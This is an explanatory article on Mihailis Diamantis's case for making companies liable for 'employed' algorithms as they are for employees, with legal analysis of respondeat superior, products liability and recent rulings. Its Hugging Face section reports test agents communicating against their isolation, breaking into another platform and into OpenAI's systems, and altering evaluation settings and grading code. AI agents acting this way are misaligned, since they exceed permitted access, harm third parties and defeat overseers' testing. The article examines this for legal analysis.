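# Employed algorithms: Mihailis Diamantis's case for holding companies liable for AI as they are for employees

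## How companies answer for employees, and the gap algorithms are said to leave

When an employee injures someone in the course of work, American law usually lets the victim recover from the employer as well as from the employee. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, meaning that one party is liable for harm caused by another because of the relation between them. Companies now use software for a good deal of work that employees used to do, such as deciding who gets a loan or what price to charge, and it is less clear who is liable when the software causes harm.

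Mihailis Diamantis, a professor of law at the University of Iowa with a courtesy appointment in philosophy, proposes that a company be liable for harms caused by its "employed" algorithms just as if a human employee had caused them. In *Employed Algorithms*, which the *Duke Law Journal* published in January 2023, he calls an algorithm "employed" when a company has substantial control over it and draws substantial benefits from it.

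The proposal is worth adopting only if existing law falls short. In an earlier article, *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), Diamantis argues at greatest length that it does, starting with how companies become liable at all.

### Respondeat superior

American law treats a company as a person. Lawmakers put companies under the rules that already bound human beings instead of writing a separate code. A statute that forbids "any person" to do something therefore normally forbids companies to do it too. Diamantis's example is the False Claims Act, under which any person who presents a fraudulent claim to the US government is liable.

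That leaves open how to tell when a company has broken the rule. Most civil and criminal liability requires an injurious act and a mental state such as intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. With a human suspect, investigators can ask who stamped the claim and what that person knew. A company has no body or mind of its own, so judges borrowed respondeat superior ("let the master answer") from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. This doctrine treats an employee's acts, knowledge and intentions as the company's. English courts applied it as early as 1691, and the US Supreme Court approved its use in criminal cases against companies in 1909.

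Two conditions limit the rule. The employee must act within the scope of employment, meaning work the employer assigned or conduct subject to the employer's control, and must intend at least partly to benefit the employer. Both conditions are fairly easy to meet. An employee who disobeys direct orders can still be within the scope of employment, as a federal appeals court held against Hilton Hotels in 1972. The employee's main motive can be selfish, and the company need not actually benefit. So a salesman who bribes a buyer mainly to earn his own bonus, against written company policy, can still make the company guilty of bribery. One appeals court went further in 1987 and combined what different employees knew, so that if three clerks each understood one part of a reporting duty, the bank was treated as understanding all of it. Few other courts have followed that decision.

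Critics usually complain that respondeat superior is too broad. They call it unfair that a firm is liable even when it trained its employees well and forbade the conduct, and they argue that fear of liability makes firms spend more on compliance than the prevented harm is worth. Diamantis had made the second criticism himself, but in 2021 he builds on the rule anyway. He reasons that a company is usually better placed than anyone else to train, watch and discipline its staff. He also thinks that judges, who developed the rule over centuries, are unlikely to drop it, and that a modest extension by them has better prospects than a new statute from Congress. He concludes that the rule is, if anything, too narrow, because courts apply it on the assumption that companies act only through human beings. Extending it to software could bring the same unfairness that critics already see in the rule.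 Diamantis's control and benefit test is meant to address this by sparing companies that could not have fixed the algorithm or never sought to gain from it.

### The accountability gap

Diamantis uses the phrase "accountability gap" for cases where an algorithm causes harm and existing rules make no person or company liable. His argument starts with the fact that algorithms are not legal persons, so nobody can sue or prosecute them, and they have no body to jail or money to take. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), he notes that the victim bears the loss when a typhoon causes harm, while a person who causes harm may have to pay or face punishment. Algorithms, as trainable artifacts with an off switch, fit neither case. Some scholars would therefore make sophisticated algorithms legal persons. Diamantis thinks this would require drastic changes to the law. He also worries that algorithms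 would gain rights, because legal rights tend to accompany legal duties. Companies, for example, won rights to political speech and religious freedom after they became legal persons.

Most of his argument depends on his next claim, that a learned system can do harm even when no human did anything wrong. In older software, a programmer wrote every rule, and a bad output usually came from a bad rule. In machine learning, programmers specify a goal, run the system through many examples and tell it each time whether it succeeded, and the system adjusts itself until it performs well. (Diamantis describes the system as updating its own code, but more exactly, training changes its numerical parameters and can leave the surrounding code unchanged.) The finished system may reach its goal in a way nobody anticipated, and often nobody can work out afterwards why it did what it did. Even if everyone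 involved was careful, the system may turn down borrowers of one race more often than those of another.

He also points to practical problems. The programmers often work for a different company from the one that uses the algorithm. Harm can come from an unexpected interaction between one firm's algorithm, a second firm's way of using it and a third firm's hardware. In a large team, each programmer's code may be necessary for the harm but not enough to cause it alone. These are real obstacles for a plaintiff because they make fault hard to find or mean that it belongs to someone else, but they do not show that nobody was at fault.

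Even the pure case is rarer than it sounds. A manager who puts a self-taught lending system to work without ever checking its decisions by race could easily have predicted the kind of error it made, though not the particular error. That looks like negligence, which respondeat superior passes on to the company. Diamantis grants in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, a short piece of September 2019, that the rule may help wherever recklessness or negligence is enough. But he replies that many of the most important statutes on corporate wrongdoing require purpose or knowledge, which a merely careless manager lacks. The gap is therefore much deeper in some areas of law than in others, a difference that the phrase "accountability gap" somewhat obscures.

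Respondeat superior does not apply where no employee did wrong, because the rule attributes an employee's act and mental state to the company and cannot supply either one itself. Victims then have to look for an earlier careless step by a person, as Wanda Holbrook's husband did after an assembly robot killed her, or bear the loss themselves. In *Who Pays for AI Injury?* (2020), Diamantis calls leaving the loss with victims unjust, unfair to the few who are harmed by a technology that benefits many, and inefficient, because a firm that does not pay for harm has little reason to prevent it.

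On Diamantis's account, a bank that replaces its loan officers with software sheds both their salaries and the liability they could have brought on it. He therefore predicts that firms will automate where it would not otherwise pay, and before they have tested the software properly. In the abstract of *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), his first article on the subject, he warns that companies will grow steadily more immune as responsibility passes from employees to algorithms. In the abstract of the 2023 Duke article, he writes that some corporations have already found the loophole and are automating fast to limit their liability. That motive is hard to establish, since lower costs and greater speed would explain the same behavior. If his argument is sound, companies do have this incentive, but the argument does not establish how strong it is compared with the savings on wages.

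Diamantis distinguishes most sharply between harms the law can already handle and harms it cannot when he discusses price-fixing. In a case that the Justice Department official Andrew Finch described in a 2017 speech, two poster sellers on Amazon Marketplace agreed to stop competing with each other. One programmed its software to find the lowest price from any outside competitor for a given poster and go just below it. The other programmed its software to match the first seller's price. The scheme then needed little human involvement beyond spot checks by the conspirators. Prosecutors had no difficulty with the case, because people had made the agreement and designed the software to carry it out, using it as a tool much as a driver uses a car. The collusion was therefore theirs, so executives faced charges, and respondeat superior attributed the conduct to the companies.

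Now suppose two retailers each install a pricing system that learns from experience, and both systems settle on high matching prices without anyone intending it. Customers pay as much as they would have paid the poster conspirators. But the offense requires an agreement, and no employee made one. When Diamantis wrote in 2021, no antitrust case had yet alleged purely algorithmic collusion.

The example does not show the gap as clearly as he suggests, because American antitrust law does not forbid parallel prices as such. Two human pricing managers who tracked each other's prices and gradually arrived at the same high price, with no understanding between them, would not have broken the law against price-fixing either. If the aim is to treat software like staff, learned collusion falls within the gap only where the systems do something that a court would call an agreement if people had done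 it, such as signaling to each other, and it is not obvious how a court would tell when they had done so.

### Products liability

A company can also be liable without any misconduct by its employees. Under products liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries the defect causes, however careful its staff were. Diamantis gives several reasons why products liability is inadequate for algorithms, even though it seems well suited to them because it doesn't require finding a person at fault.

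Many algorithms that hurt people are not products. Diamantis uses a dictionary definition of a product as something distributed commercially for use or consumption. The driving software in a car sold to the public probably qualifies, but a program that a hedge fund writes to execute its own trades or a bank builds to decide on loans does not.

The injured person is also often not the user. Diamantis relies on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law, whose 1965 provision covers physical harm to the "user or consumer" and to that person's property. Holbrook worked for the robot's user. Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber car struck and killed in 2018, was a pedestrian. People whom a lending algorithm turns away are customers for loans, not for lending software. This is the weakest of his reasons where bystanders are concerned.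 He acknowledges that some states let them sue but treats those states as exceptions. But California's Supreme Court had allowed such suits in 1969, and the Institute's 1998 Restatement covers harm to "persons", without limiting it to users or consumers. The limit to physical harm is a stronger point, because it excludes discrimination, market manipulation and inflated prices, which make up most of his examples.

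Products liability is also purely civil. Victims can win compensation under it, but no one can be convicted, and Diamantis holds that the worst conduct calls for the public condemnation of a criminal verdict. He would not want to extend products liability to criminal cases either, because it does not require culpability, which most people regard as a precondition of punishment. His last objection, on policy grounds, is that strict liability would slow the development of useful algorithms and put American firms at a disadvantage to foreign ones. That objection fits a little awkwardly with his own proposal, which would also make companies pay for harms that no employee could have foreseen.

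### Courts and legislatures since 2021

Several later rulings and statutes bear on these premises. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided on February 14, 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia heard a small claim from Jake Moffatt, a passenger who had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for the bereaved. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The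 tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

The ruling rests on negligence. The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It did not name a careless employee or learn how the chatbot worked, which the airline never explained. So a tribunal can sometimes place the duty of care directly on the company. That weakens the premise that a company without a guilty employee goes free, at least for wrongs that need only carelessness, but it does not disprove the gap. The decision comes from a Canadian small-claims body and does not bind American courts.

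California has barred a similar defense by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim, including intent where the claim requires it, and defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability.

Product liability law has gone further. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, allowed product claims against the maker of a chatbot app to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. That helps people hurt by software sold or offered to the public, but it doesn't reach the bank's in-house lending program. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853,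 is broader. It defines software as a product, protects any injured individual, user or not, and counts a firm that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. These provisions answer two of Diamantis's objections for Europe. But the directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, not discrimination or purely financial loss, and it creates no crimes.

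*Mobley v. Workday* is a proposed class action over discrimination in a federal court in California. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants, and Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers who had turned him down. On July 12, 2024, the court dismissed the theory that Workday was an employment agency but let the claim that it was the employers' agent proceed to discovery, the law firm Seyfarth reports. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal statutes involved, had urged the court to let the case go on, according to HULR's *AI As An Employment Agent*. Like Diamantis, the court looked at function. An agent to whom employers delegate their traditional work, here rejecting or advancing candidates, may itself be liable as an employer, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential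 Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). But the agent in this case is Workday, which as a company is already a legal person, so the court did not need to decide the algorithm's legal status. The ruling extends liability from the deployer, the business that uses the software, to the developer that built it, though it settles only that Mobley's allegations were sufficient to go forward.

The court dismissed Mobley's claims under California's employment statute but allowed him to amend them. In June 2026, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that Workday would have to face California claims over its screening software.

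How the court treated the different federal claims in 2024 matters more for Diamantis. As Cooley notes, the claim of disparate impact survived, which alleges that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, whatever anyone intended. In 2019 Diamantis had cited scholarship that doubted whether plaintiffs could use such claims against algorithms, and on this point the case has so far gone better for them than he expected. The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. A more recent working paper on corporate liability, *AI accountability from the outside in*, also finds that the remaining trouble lies in rules that require knowledge or intent, when an AI system has done the harm and no human or company had that state of mind.

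## When an algorithm counts as employed: control and benefit

Diamantis's definition in the 2023 article has two parts: the company "exercises substantial control" over the algorithm, and it also gains substantially from it. Whether an algorithm qualifies does not depend on how sophisticated it is.

Software has no employment contract and earns no wages, so Diamantis defends the word "employed" by drawing on functional descriptions of employment that the law already uses. These look at what a worker does in the business and who directs the work, whatever the contract calls the relationship. *Reimagining Workers’ Rights in the Gig Economy*, a New York State Bar Association article, says the common-law test depends on the right to control the manner and means of the work, including how, when and where the worker does it. In *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, a post for a New York University law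 journal, Brady likewise reads the labor model as looking at the role an actor plays in the firm, without treating a lack of consciousness or legal personhood as settling whether the actor is employed. Brady cites *Barfield*, a 2008 case in which a federal appeals court found that a New York hospital employed a nursing assistant whom outside agencies had referred and paid.

In cases like *Barfield*, everyone agrees that the worker is, or at least could be, someone's employee, and the court only has to decide whose. Diamantis applies the same criteria to algorithms, which cannot be employees under current law. He therefore needs a separate reason to think the criteria still make sense without a human worker.

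In *The Body Corporate* (2020), Diamantis argues that a company has no natural boundary between the parts that act for it and the parts that don't. Courts draw that boundary, and he thinks they drew it around individual employees through historical inertia. If the boundary is a matter of policy, it should be drawn to serve particular purposes. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), Diamantis names two, prevention and fairness, and derives from each a condition for treating an algorithm's act as the company's. He calls this the beneficial-control account. It covers only the act and leaves the company's state of mind to a separate inquiry.

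### Control

A company liable for its employees has to weigh the cost of training and supervision against the cost of the harm they do, and it usually knows more about both than a court does. Control matters because liability prevents harm only if the company can do something about it.

Diamantis argues that the same reasoning covers software. A firm can't guarantee that a learning system will always obey the law, any more than it can guarantee that its staff will. But it can choose training data carefully, test the system before release, audit it afterwards and fix problems as they appear. It can also shut the system down, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages.

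With employees, courts can judge control by one rough sign, whether the person was acting within the scope of employment, because nearly every employer can promote, dismiss and set pay. Companies' relations with software vary more, because different firms may design, own, use and update the same algorithm. Diamantis would therefore have courts look for four powers:

- the power to design the algorithm
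- the power to modify it
- the power to override its decisions
- the power to shut it down

A company can hold a power indirectly if it has enough legal or economic influence to make another company act. No single power is decisive, but a company with more of them has more control. Several companies can have control at once.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the worry that, under any control test, operators of AI programs could avoid liability by failing to control them. The 2021 account addresses this by covering injuries that the company had "the substantial power to prevent". A firm with an off switch has that power even if it never checks its system. The 2023 definition is less clear because it refers to control that a company "exercises", and a court that read the word literally would let companies avoid liability through neglect.

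### Benefit

Prevention does not explain why it is fair to make the company pay. When a court fines a company, the money ultimately comes from shareholders, employees and creditors, most of whom could not have stopped the wrongdoing. Diamantis replies that these people also gain when the company does well, so it is fair for them to share its losses when its business hurts someone. He admits that this argument works best for shareholders, who gain and lose in proportion to what they own. Employees who get big bonuses in good years probably also have the safest jobs in bad years.

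Diamantis gives the same reason for holding companies liable for their employees' misconduct. It would be unfair for an employer to keep the benefits of its employees' work but disclaim the harm to society. This argument doesn't depend on humans doing the work, so he extends it to any algorithm whose productive benefits a company claims for itself.

### Why he requires both

Diamantis rejects control as a sufficient test because of cases like social media platforms. The company that runs a platform designed it and can modify it, override anything on it and take it down. If a user stole someone's identity through the platform, the theft would count as the company's act under a pure control test, even if the company had supervised the platform responsibly. He thinks that would be unfair and would discourage innovation. He notes that in the 1990s Congress protected online services from liability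 for what their users publish, and he partly credits that protection for the later success of American social media companies.

A test based on benefit alone would make customers liable for harm done by the algorithms they use. Diamantis cites estimates that Google earns between $10.09 and $359 from each user, while the average user values internet search at about $17,500. These are rough numbers from press articles and a radio program, and they cover only individuals because data on Google's corporate users was unavailable. They still support his point that users get most of the value of a search engine. Yet he thinks it would be absurd to hold users liable when the search engine misuses personal data. Users don't meet the control condition because they cannot redesign the search engine or switch it off.

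The benefit condition is much less effective at protecting the platform from liability, because the platform makes a lot of money from the same algorithms that the identity thief misused. Diamantis avoids this problem by assuming that the company does not profit from the illegal use itself. But when he applies the test to Uber, he counts the benefit of self-driving software in general, although Uber did not benefit from its car hitting someone. If courts consider the benefit of the algorithm as a whole, as the wording of the 2023 definition suggests, the platform remains liable. If they consider the benefit of the harmful act, the test excludes most accidents and covers only profitable wrongs such as price collusion.

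Diamantis also says control generally brings benefit, because a company will modify or discontinue software that does not benefit it. If so, the benefit condition will rarely excuse a company that has control. The real difference between the platform and Uber seems to be that a user chose to misuse the platform, and neither condition covers who caused the harm.

### Elaine Herzberg and Wanda Holbrook

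Diamantis applies the combined test to the two deaths that open his 2021 article. He finds it easy to apply to Elaine Herzberg's death. Uber designed, monitored and modified the software, could shut it down, and could override it through a backup driver. It also expected to benefit. On his account, Uber itself was driving the car. That would not have been enough to convict Uber, because the Arizona misdemeanor he mentions requires "reckless disregard for the safety of persons".

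Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who seems to have been looking down before the crash. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The guilty plea weakens Diamantis's claim that no legally responsible human was driving. Vasquez was working for Uber at the time, so in a civil suit respondeat superior could probably have made the company liable for the driver's carelessness without any new test.

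Diamantis's approach still has some merit here. He points out that people who monitor self-driving cars predictably lose attention, and that blaming the monitor made it easier for Uber to distance itself from the death. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for this pattern, in which liability falls on the nearest human operator even though that person has limited control. If the driving counted as Uber's own act, a court could examine the company's conduct directly.

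Holbrook's case is harder. She was a maintenance worker at Ventra Ionia, a car-parts plant in Michigan. According to her husband's complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, a robot from a neighboring section entered the one where she was working and crushed her head between two trailer-hitch assemblies. Ventra Ionia benefited from the robot, but it does not seem to have designed it, and Diamantis could not establish whether it could modify, override or stop it. If Ventra Ionia could not, responsibility under the test would fall on the company that designed the robot or on one that could update it and shut it down. If no company had those powers, he would go back to respondeat superior, because the employee who approved a robot without such safeguards may have been negligent.

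CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot* reports that state regulators proposed a $7,000 fine for the plant, and that inspectors said a lockout device could have halted the machine when Holbrook entered the robot's cell. This helps with the question Diamantis left open, because it suggests that Ventra Ionia could have had at least the power to shut the robot down. That might not have helped Holbrook's husband, though, because Michigan, like other states, generally gives the families of workers killed on the job workers' compensation and bars them from suing the employer for negligence. Diamantis does not discuss this bar, which is also an obstacle to his fallback.

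William Holbrook sued five other companies, three as makers of the robots and two for helping install them. Law360's case page, *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, reports that a federal judge cleared one robot maker in August 2019 because none of its machines were involved. The latest ruling it lists, from September 20, 2021, released the parts maker Flex-N-Gate because state law barred the negligence claims. A decision in the case on the same date held that software is a product, which helps people in Holbrook's position, but Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) warns that it may be an outlier.

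### A shop's customer-service agent

Many companies now rent their software from an AI developer. The following example, which is not Diamantis's, applies the test to that arrangement. An online furniture shop runs a customer-service agent on a language model that another company built and hosts. The agent answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds. For several weeks it wrongly tells customers whose furniture arrived broken that they cannot get a refund.

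| | Developer of the model | Shop that deploys the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Trained the model | Wrote the agent's instructions and chose its documents and tools |
| Modify | Can retrain or replace the model | Can rewrite the instructions, but not retrain the model |
| Override | Can filter answers, but cannot grant a refund | Can have staff take over a chat or reverse a refusal |
| Shut down | Can cut off the shop's access | Can switch the agent off |
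| Influence over the other firm | Can set conditions for using the model | Can threaten to change supplier, though a small shop has little leverage |
| Benefit | Earns usage fees | Saves wages and can answer customers at night |

The shop has some form of every power, so its control is probably substantial. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly suggests that, for vicarious liability, a deployer probably has enough control if it can configure, constrain and terminate the agent. The developer also has some form of every power, and both firms benefit, so both may employ the agent, much as a hospital and a staffing agency can both employ the same nurse. The customers benefit from quick answers but have no control over the agent, so they don't count as employers under the test.

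Whether the developer qualifies depends on what counts as "the algorithm". If it is the model, the developer has extensive control over it and earns a great deal from it across all its customers. If it is the shop's particular agent, the developer may earn only a small monthly fee from it and know nothing about the shop's refund policy. Diamantis does not specify in his definition which meaning to use. One way to decide is to return to his reason for caring about control and ask who could have prevented this injury. If the shop gave the agent an outdated policy, the shop could have prevented it. If the agent had the right policy and made up a different one, the developer could have done more to prevent the injury, although the shop could have caught the error by checking some conversations.

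The answer would change if the shop downloaded the model and ran it on its own computers. The developer would still have designed the model but could no longer modify the shop's copy, override it or shut it down. The developer might also earn nothing from the shop. The shop would then probably be the model's only employer.

When both firms qualify, Diamantis accepts that the victim may have several possible defendants. He presents his account as a way of apportioning liability among the companies involved with an algorithm, but it identifies the liable companies without setting each one's share of the damages. Courts would have to divide the damages under the ordinary rules for multiple defendants.

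### Vagueness, evidence and software nobody controls

The word "substantial" has no precise threshold, and Diamantis admits that this makes his test unpredictable. The test is also expensive to apply, because the parties must find out who could do what to the algorithm and who made money from it. This takes more work when several companies share those powers and benefits. He says it would be disingenuous to trivialize these costs.

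Diamantis argues that the alternatives to his test would be worse. A bright-line rule, such as a speed limit, is easy to apply and predict, but it depends on only a few facts and so sometimes gives the wrong result. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, is less certain but can fit the law's purpose more closely. The choice between them depends on whether the rule's errors would do more harm than the standard's uncertainty. Diamantis notes that the law already applies standards to companies, for example when it requires accounting controls that give "reasonable assurances" against foreign bribery.

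Diamantis then considers three alternatives. He has already rejected the current rule, under which an algorithm's act is never in itself the company's act. Strict liability would still require courts to decide which company an algorithm belongs to. The third option is to keep his test but replace "substantial" with one or two specified powers and a dollar threshold. Diamantis expects companies would then divide up powers and revenue to narrowly avoid meeting the test. In the furniture example, if only the firm able to retrain the model counted as having control, every shop that rents one would escape liability.

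This is a good argument against a rigid rule, but companies can also plan around a standard. The shop could buy a package in which the vendor writes all the instructions and handles all the complaints. Diamantis could answer that the shop still has indirect control because it can cancel the contract, but that power is weak if every vendor offers the same terms. Uncertainty also undermines his reason for requiring control. Companies take precautions because they expect to pay for harm, and a shop that cannot tell whether it controls its agent may take too few, or give up a useful tool out of fear.

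The evidence may be easier to find than he suggests, at least for rented software. Contracts, account settings and logs would show most of what each firm could do, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the agent's lineage record as evidence of the deployer's control. But the companies hold these records, and a customer with one broken chair is unlikely to sue to get them.

Diamantis concedes that his test would help little with software that nobody controls or benefits from. In 2021 he regarded this as a problem for the future, when making algorithms legal persons might seem less far-fetched. A more immediate problem is software that benefits a company but that the company does not control. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* describes an "enterprise responsibility gap" in which an organization benefits from an AI system's autonomous actions but escapes liability for them. Diamantis's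 test requires both control and benefit, so it would not close that gap where control is truly missing, though a company that can still turn the system off has at least some control.

Some existing software comes close to having no controller. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the US Treasury could not sanction certain programs in Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency to hide its origin. The court reasoned that nobody could own the programs because even their creators could no longer change or remove them. Victims of such software would have to show that someone was careless in releasing it, which is close to the fallback Diamantis offers Holbrook's husband.

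## Which acts and states of mind pass to the company

An employer is liable for only some of what its staff do. A courier firm is liable when its driver hits a cyclist on the way to a customer, but usually not when the driver hits one on a private weekend trip. So after a court decides that a company employs an algorithm, it must still decide which of the algorithm's acts count as the company's, and what the company knew or intended at the time. Diamantis's articles of 2020, 2021 and 2023 approach these questions differently.

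### Scope of employment for software

In 2021 Diamantis argued that the two limits on respondeat superior, scope of employment and intent to benefit the employer, "cannot apply directly to algorithms". Software is not employed, so it cannot act within the scope of employment, and it has no mind with which to intend a benefit. He regarded the two limits as rough proxies for control and benefit, and proposed that courts examine those directly. On this account, a company acts through an algorithm much as a person acts with a hand, so nobody needs to treat the algorithm as a separate agent.

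With human staff, courts ask whether the person is an employee and whether the particular act was part of the job. The 2021 account uses the same test, control and benefit, for both questions. Once a company has substantial control over a program and benefits from it, this test leaves little basis for excluding any of the program's acts from the company's responsibility.

In the 2023 article, Diamantis would hold the company liable "just as if the algorithm were a human employee" and let plaintiffs and prosecutors use the existing rules for employees. Taken literally, this brings back both requirements he had set aside. The two articles can still be consistent if control and benefit determine whether the company employs the algorithm, and the rules on scope and intent then determine which of its acts are attributed to the company.

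Scope is fairly easy to apply to software, because companies give programs tasks, instructions and permissions, and a court can compare what a program did with these much as it would consult a job description. Intent to benefit is harder to apply. Brady objects that an AI system does not intend to benefit the company in any human sense, because it follows instructions and optimizes toward a goal. A court could ask what goal the company gave the system, or whether a person who behaved the same way would have been acting at least partly for the company. It could usually answer either question, but both replace the employee's actual motive with something else.

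The articles differ more on rogue conduct. Respondeat superior can make even a careful company liable for what a rogue employee does. In 2021 Diamantis answered that his account avoids this because it covers only acts, so a plaintiff would still have to prove the company's fault. He wanted courts to use a better measure of fault than respondeat superior. He mentioned William Laufer's proposal to ask what an average company of similar size and structure would have had in mind, and Pamela Bucy's proposal to convict only where the company's ethos encouraged the crime. He warned that his account could have the same problems as respondeat superior if courts kept using that doctrine for mental states.

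The 2023 formula seems to accept those faults. If a company is liable for a rogue employee despite good training and supervision, it would also be liable for a rogue algorithm despite good testing. This is odd, because in a July 2021 interview for Corporate Crime Reporter, *Mihailis Diamantis on the Disappearing Victims of Corporate Crime*, Diamantis called respondeat superior "so defective" that prosecutors prefer to settle. The best defense of the formula is that treating software and staff equally matters more than treating either perfectly, because a company then cannot reduce its liability by automating, even if that liability is too broad in both cases.

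### The break-in at Hugging Face

A recent incident shows how much depends on the choice of rule. The application to Diamantis's proposals is not his own.

In July 2026, while OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing its AI agents' cybersecurity skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

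Under the 2021 account, the break-in looks like OpenAI's act. OpenAI built the agents, could change them or stop the test, and ran the test to learn something useful. It makes no difference that the agents did something OpenAI had not wanted, unless OpenAI could not stop them.

A company's liability for an employee's act depends partly on the employee's purpose. Suppose a security firm tells a tester to attack only a practice network. If the tester breaks into another company's computers because that is the quickest way to finish the assignment, the tester has disobeyed orders while doing the job, and the firm is probably liable, as Hilton was for its disobedient employee. If the tester breaks in to read a former partner's email, the purpose is private, and the firm is probably not liable as an employer.

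The agents fall somewhere between these cases. They resemble an employee who burgles an examiner's office to learn how to score well on a work test. OpenAI wanted an accurate measurement, and an agent that has learned the scoring rules can spoil it. According to OpenAI, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also got into the company's own research computers that month, changed evaluation settings and took private grading code. An employee who did that would hardly be serving the employer. But the agents had no private life. So far as they had any purpose, it came from the test OpenAI had set them, and an employee's wish to serve the employer can be enough even if it is partial, mistaken and ineffective.

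Some courts avoid the question of motive. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a federal appeals court held the government liable after a drunken Coast Guard sailor, returning to his ship, turned some valve wheels and flooded the drydock that held it. He was not serving any Coast Guard purpose, but the court thought that damage by returning sailors was a risk characteristic of the Coast Guard's activities. California's courts use a similar rule. It suits software better, because a judge can decide whether escaping from the test is a typical risk of testing agents that can hack, without having to decide what the agents wanted.

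Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, proposes another limit, under which those who deploy autonomous machines are liable for wrongful harm the machines cause "in the course of deployment". This too is easier to apply than a test of motive, but it would cover Hugging Face only if a court treated an evaluation as deployment.

Brady argues that describing AI misconduct as the work of rogue employees stretches the doctrine, because an AI system's conduct is inseparable from the company's design. The Hugging Face agents make that inseparability hard to maintain, because OpenAI had designed them to work separately and they organized themselves. A company can be responsible for such conduct, but it has to be for some reason other than having designed it.

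California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This claim concerns OpenAI's own conduct, like a claim that an employer supervised its staff badly. A court can therefore decide it without asking whether the agents acted within the scope of any employment. But the state has to show that the safeguards were inadequate, while under the labor model OpenAI could be liable even if they were reasonable.

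The labor model would also raise the question of whether the company intended the act, which need not arise in a claim about poor safeguards. The main federal computer crime statute punishes someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorization. If nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in, a prosecutor would need some reason to say that OpenAI itself did.

### The extended corporate mind

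Diamantis had proposed such a reason in 2020, borrowing it from the philosophy of mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They say this of Otto's notebook, but not of every reference book, because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it without checking, and wrote the entries because he had accepted them as true.

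In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis applies this thesis to companies. He argues that if a rolodex or a calculator can be part of a person's mind, software that does a company's thinking can be part of the company's mind. He concludes that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" what is on their servers and "intend" what their automated systems decide.

In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Diamantis proposes that when a company uses algorithms to fill the roles of employees, courts should treat it as having the same mental states as a company that showed the same pattern of behavior through employees. He attributes the mental state directly to the company to avoid what he calls "science fictions like robot minds", so the algorithm itself needs no beliefs or intentions.

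That differs from respondeat superior, in which an individual employee's knowledge or intent passes to the employer. It also gives courts something the labor model otherwise lacks. If they treat an algorithm as an employee, they need a way to determine what it knew, and they can do so by comparing it with human staff.

### Two examples

The rule works best in cases of insider trading. Suppose a bank's advisers are helping one company prepare a secret bid for another, and they save the plans on the bank's servers. A permissions error gives the bank's trading program access to those servers. The program reads the plans and buys shares in the target the next morning. No trader has seen the plans, and the advisers don't know about the purchase.

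Diamantis cites a Securities and Exchange Commission rule under which liability depends on whether the buyer was aware of the inside information when trading. A prosecutor has trouble proving that under respondeat superior, because the advisers were aware of the bid but did not trade, and nobody on the trading desk was aware of it. Combining what different employees knew might help, but few courts allow that. The same rule gives a company a defense if "the individual making the investment decision" was unaware of the information and the company had reasonable policies against such trades, but in this case no individual made the decision.

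Under the 2020 approach, a court would begin with the program's role as a trader. It would then imagine a bank that did the same things through people, with a human trader who opened a confidential file in the evening and the next morning bought shares they had never shown any interest in. Most judges would infer that the trader knew about the bid and bought because of it, so the court would treat the real bank as having known about the bid and traded on it. The prosecutor would still have to prove the rest of the offense, such as the breach of a duty to keep the plans confidential.

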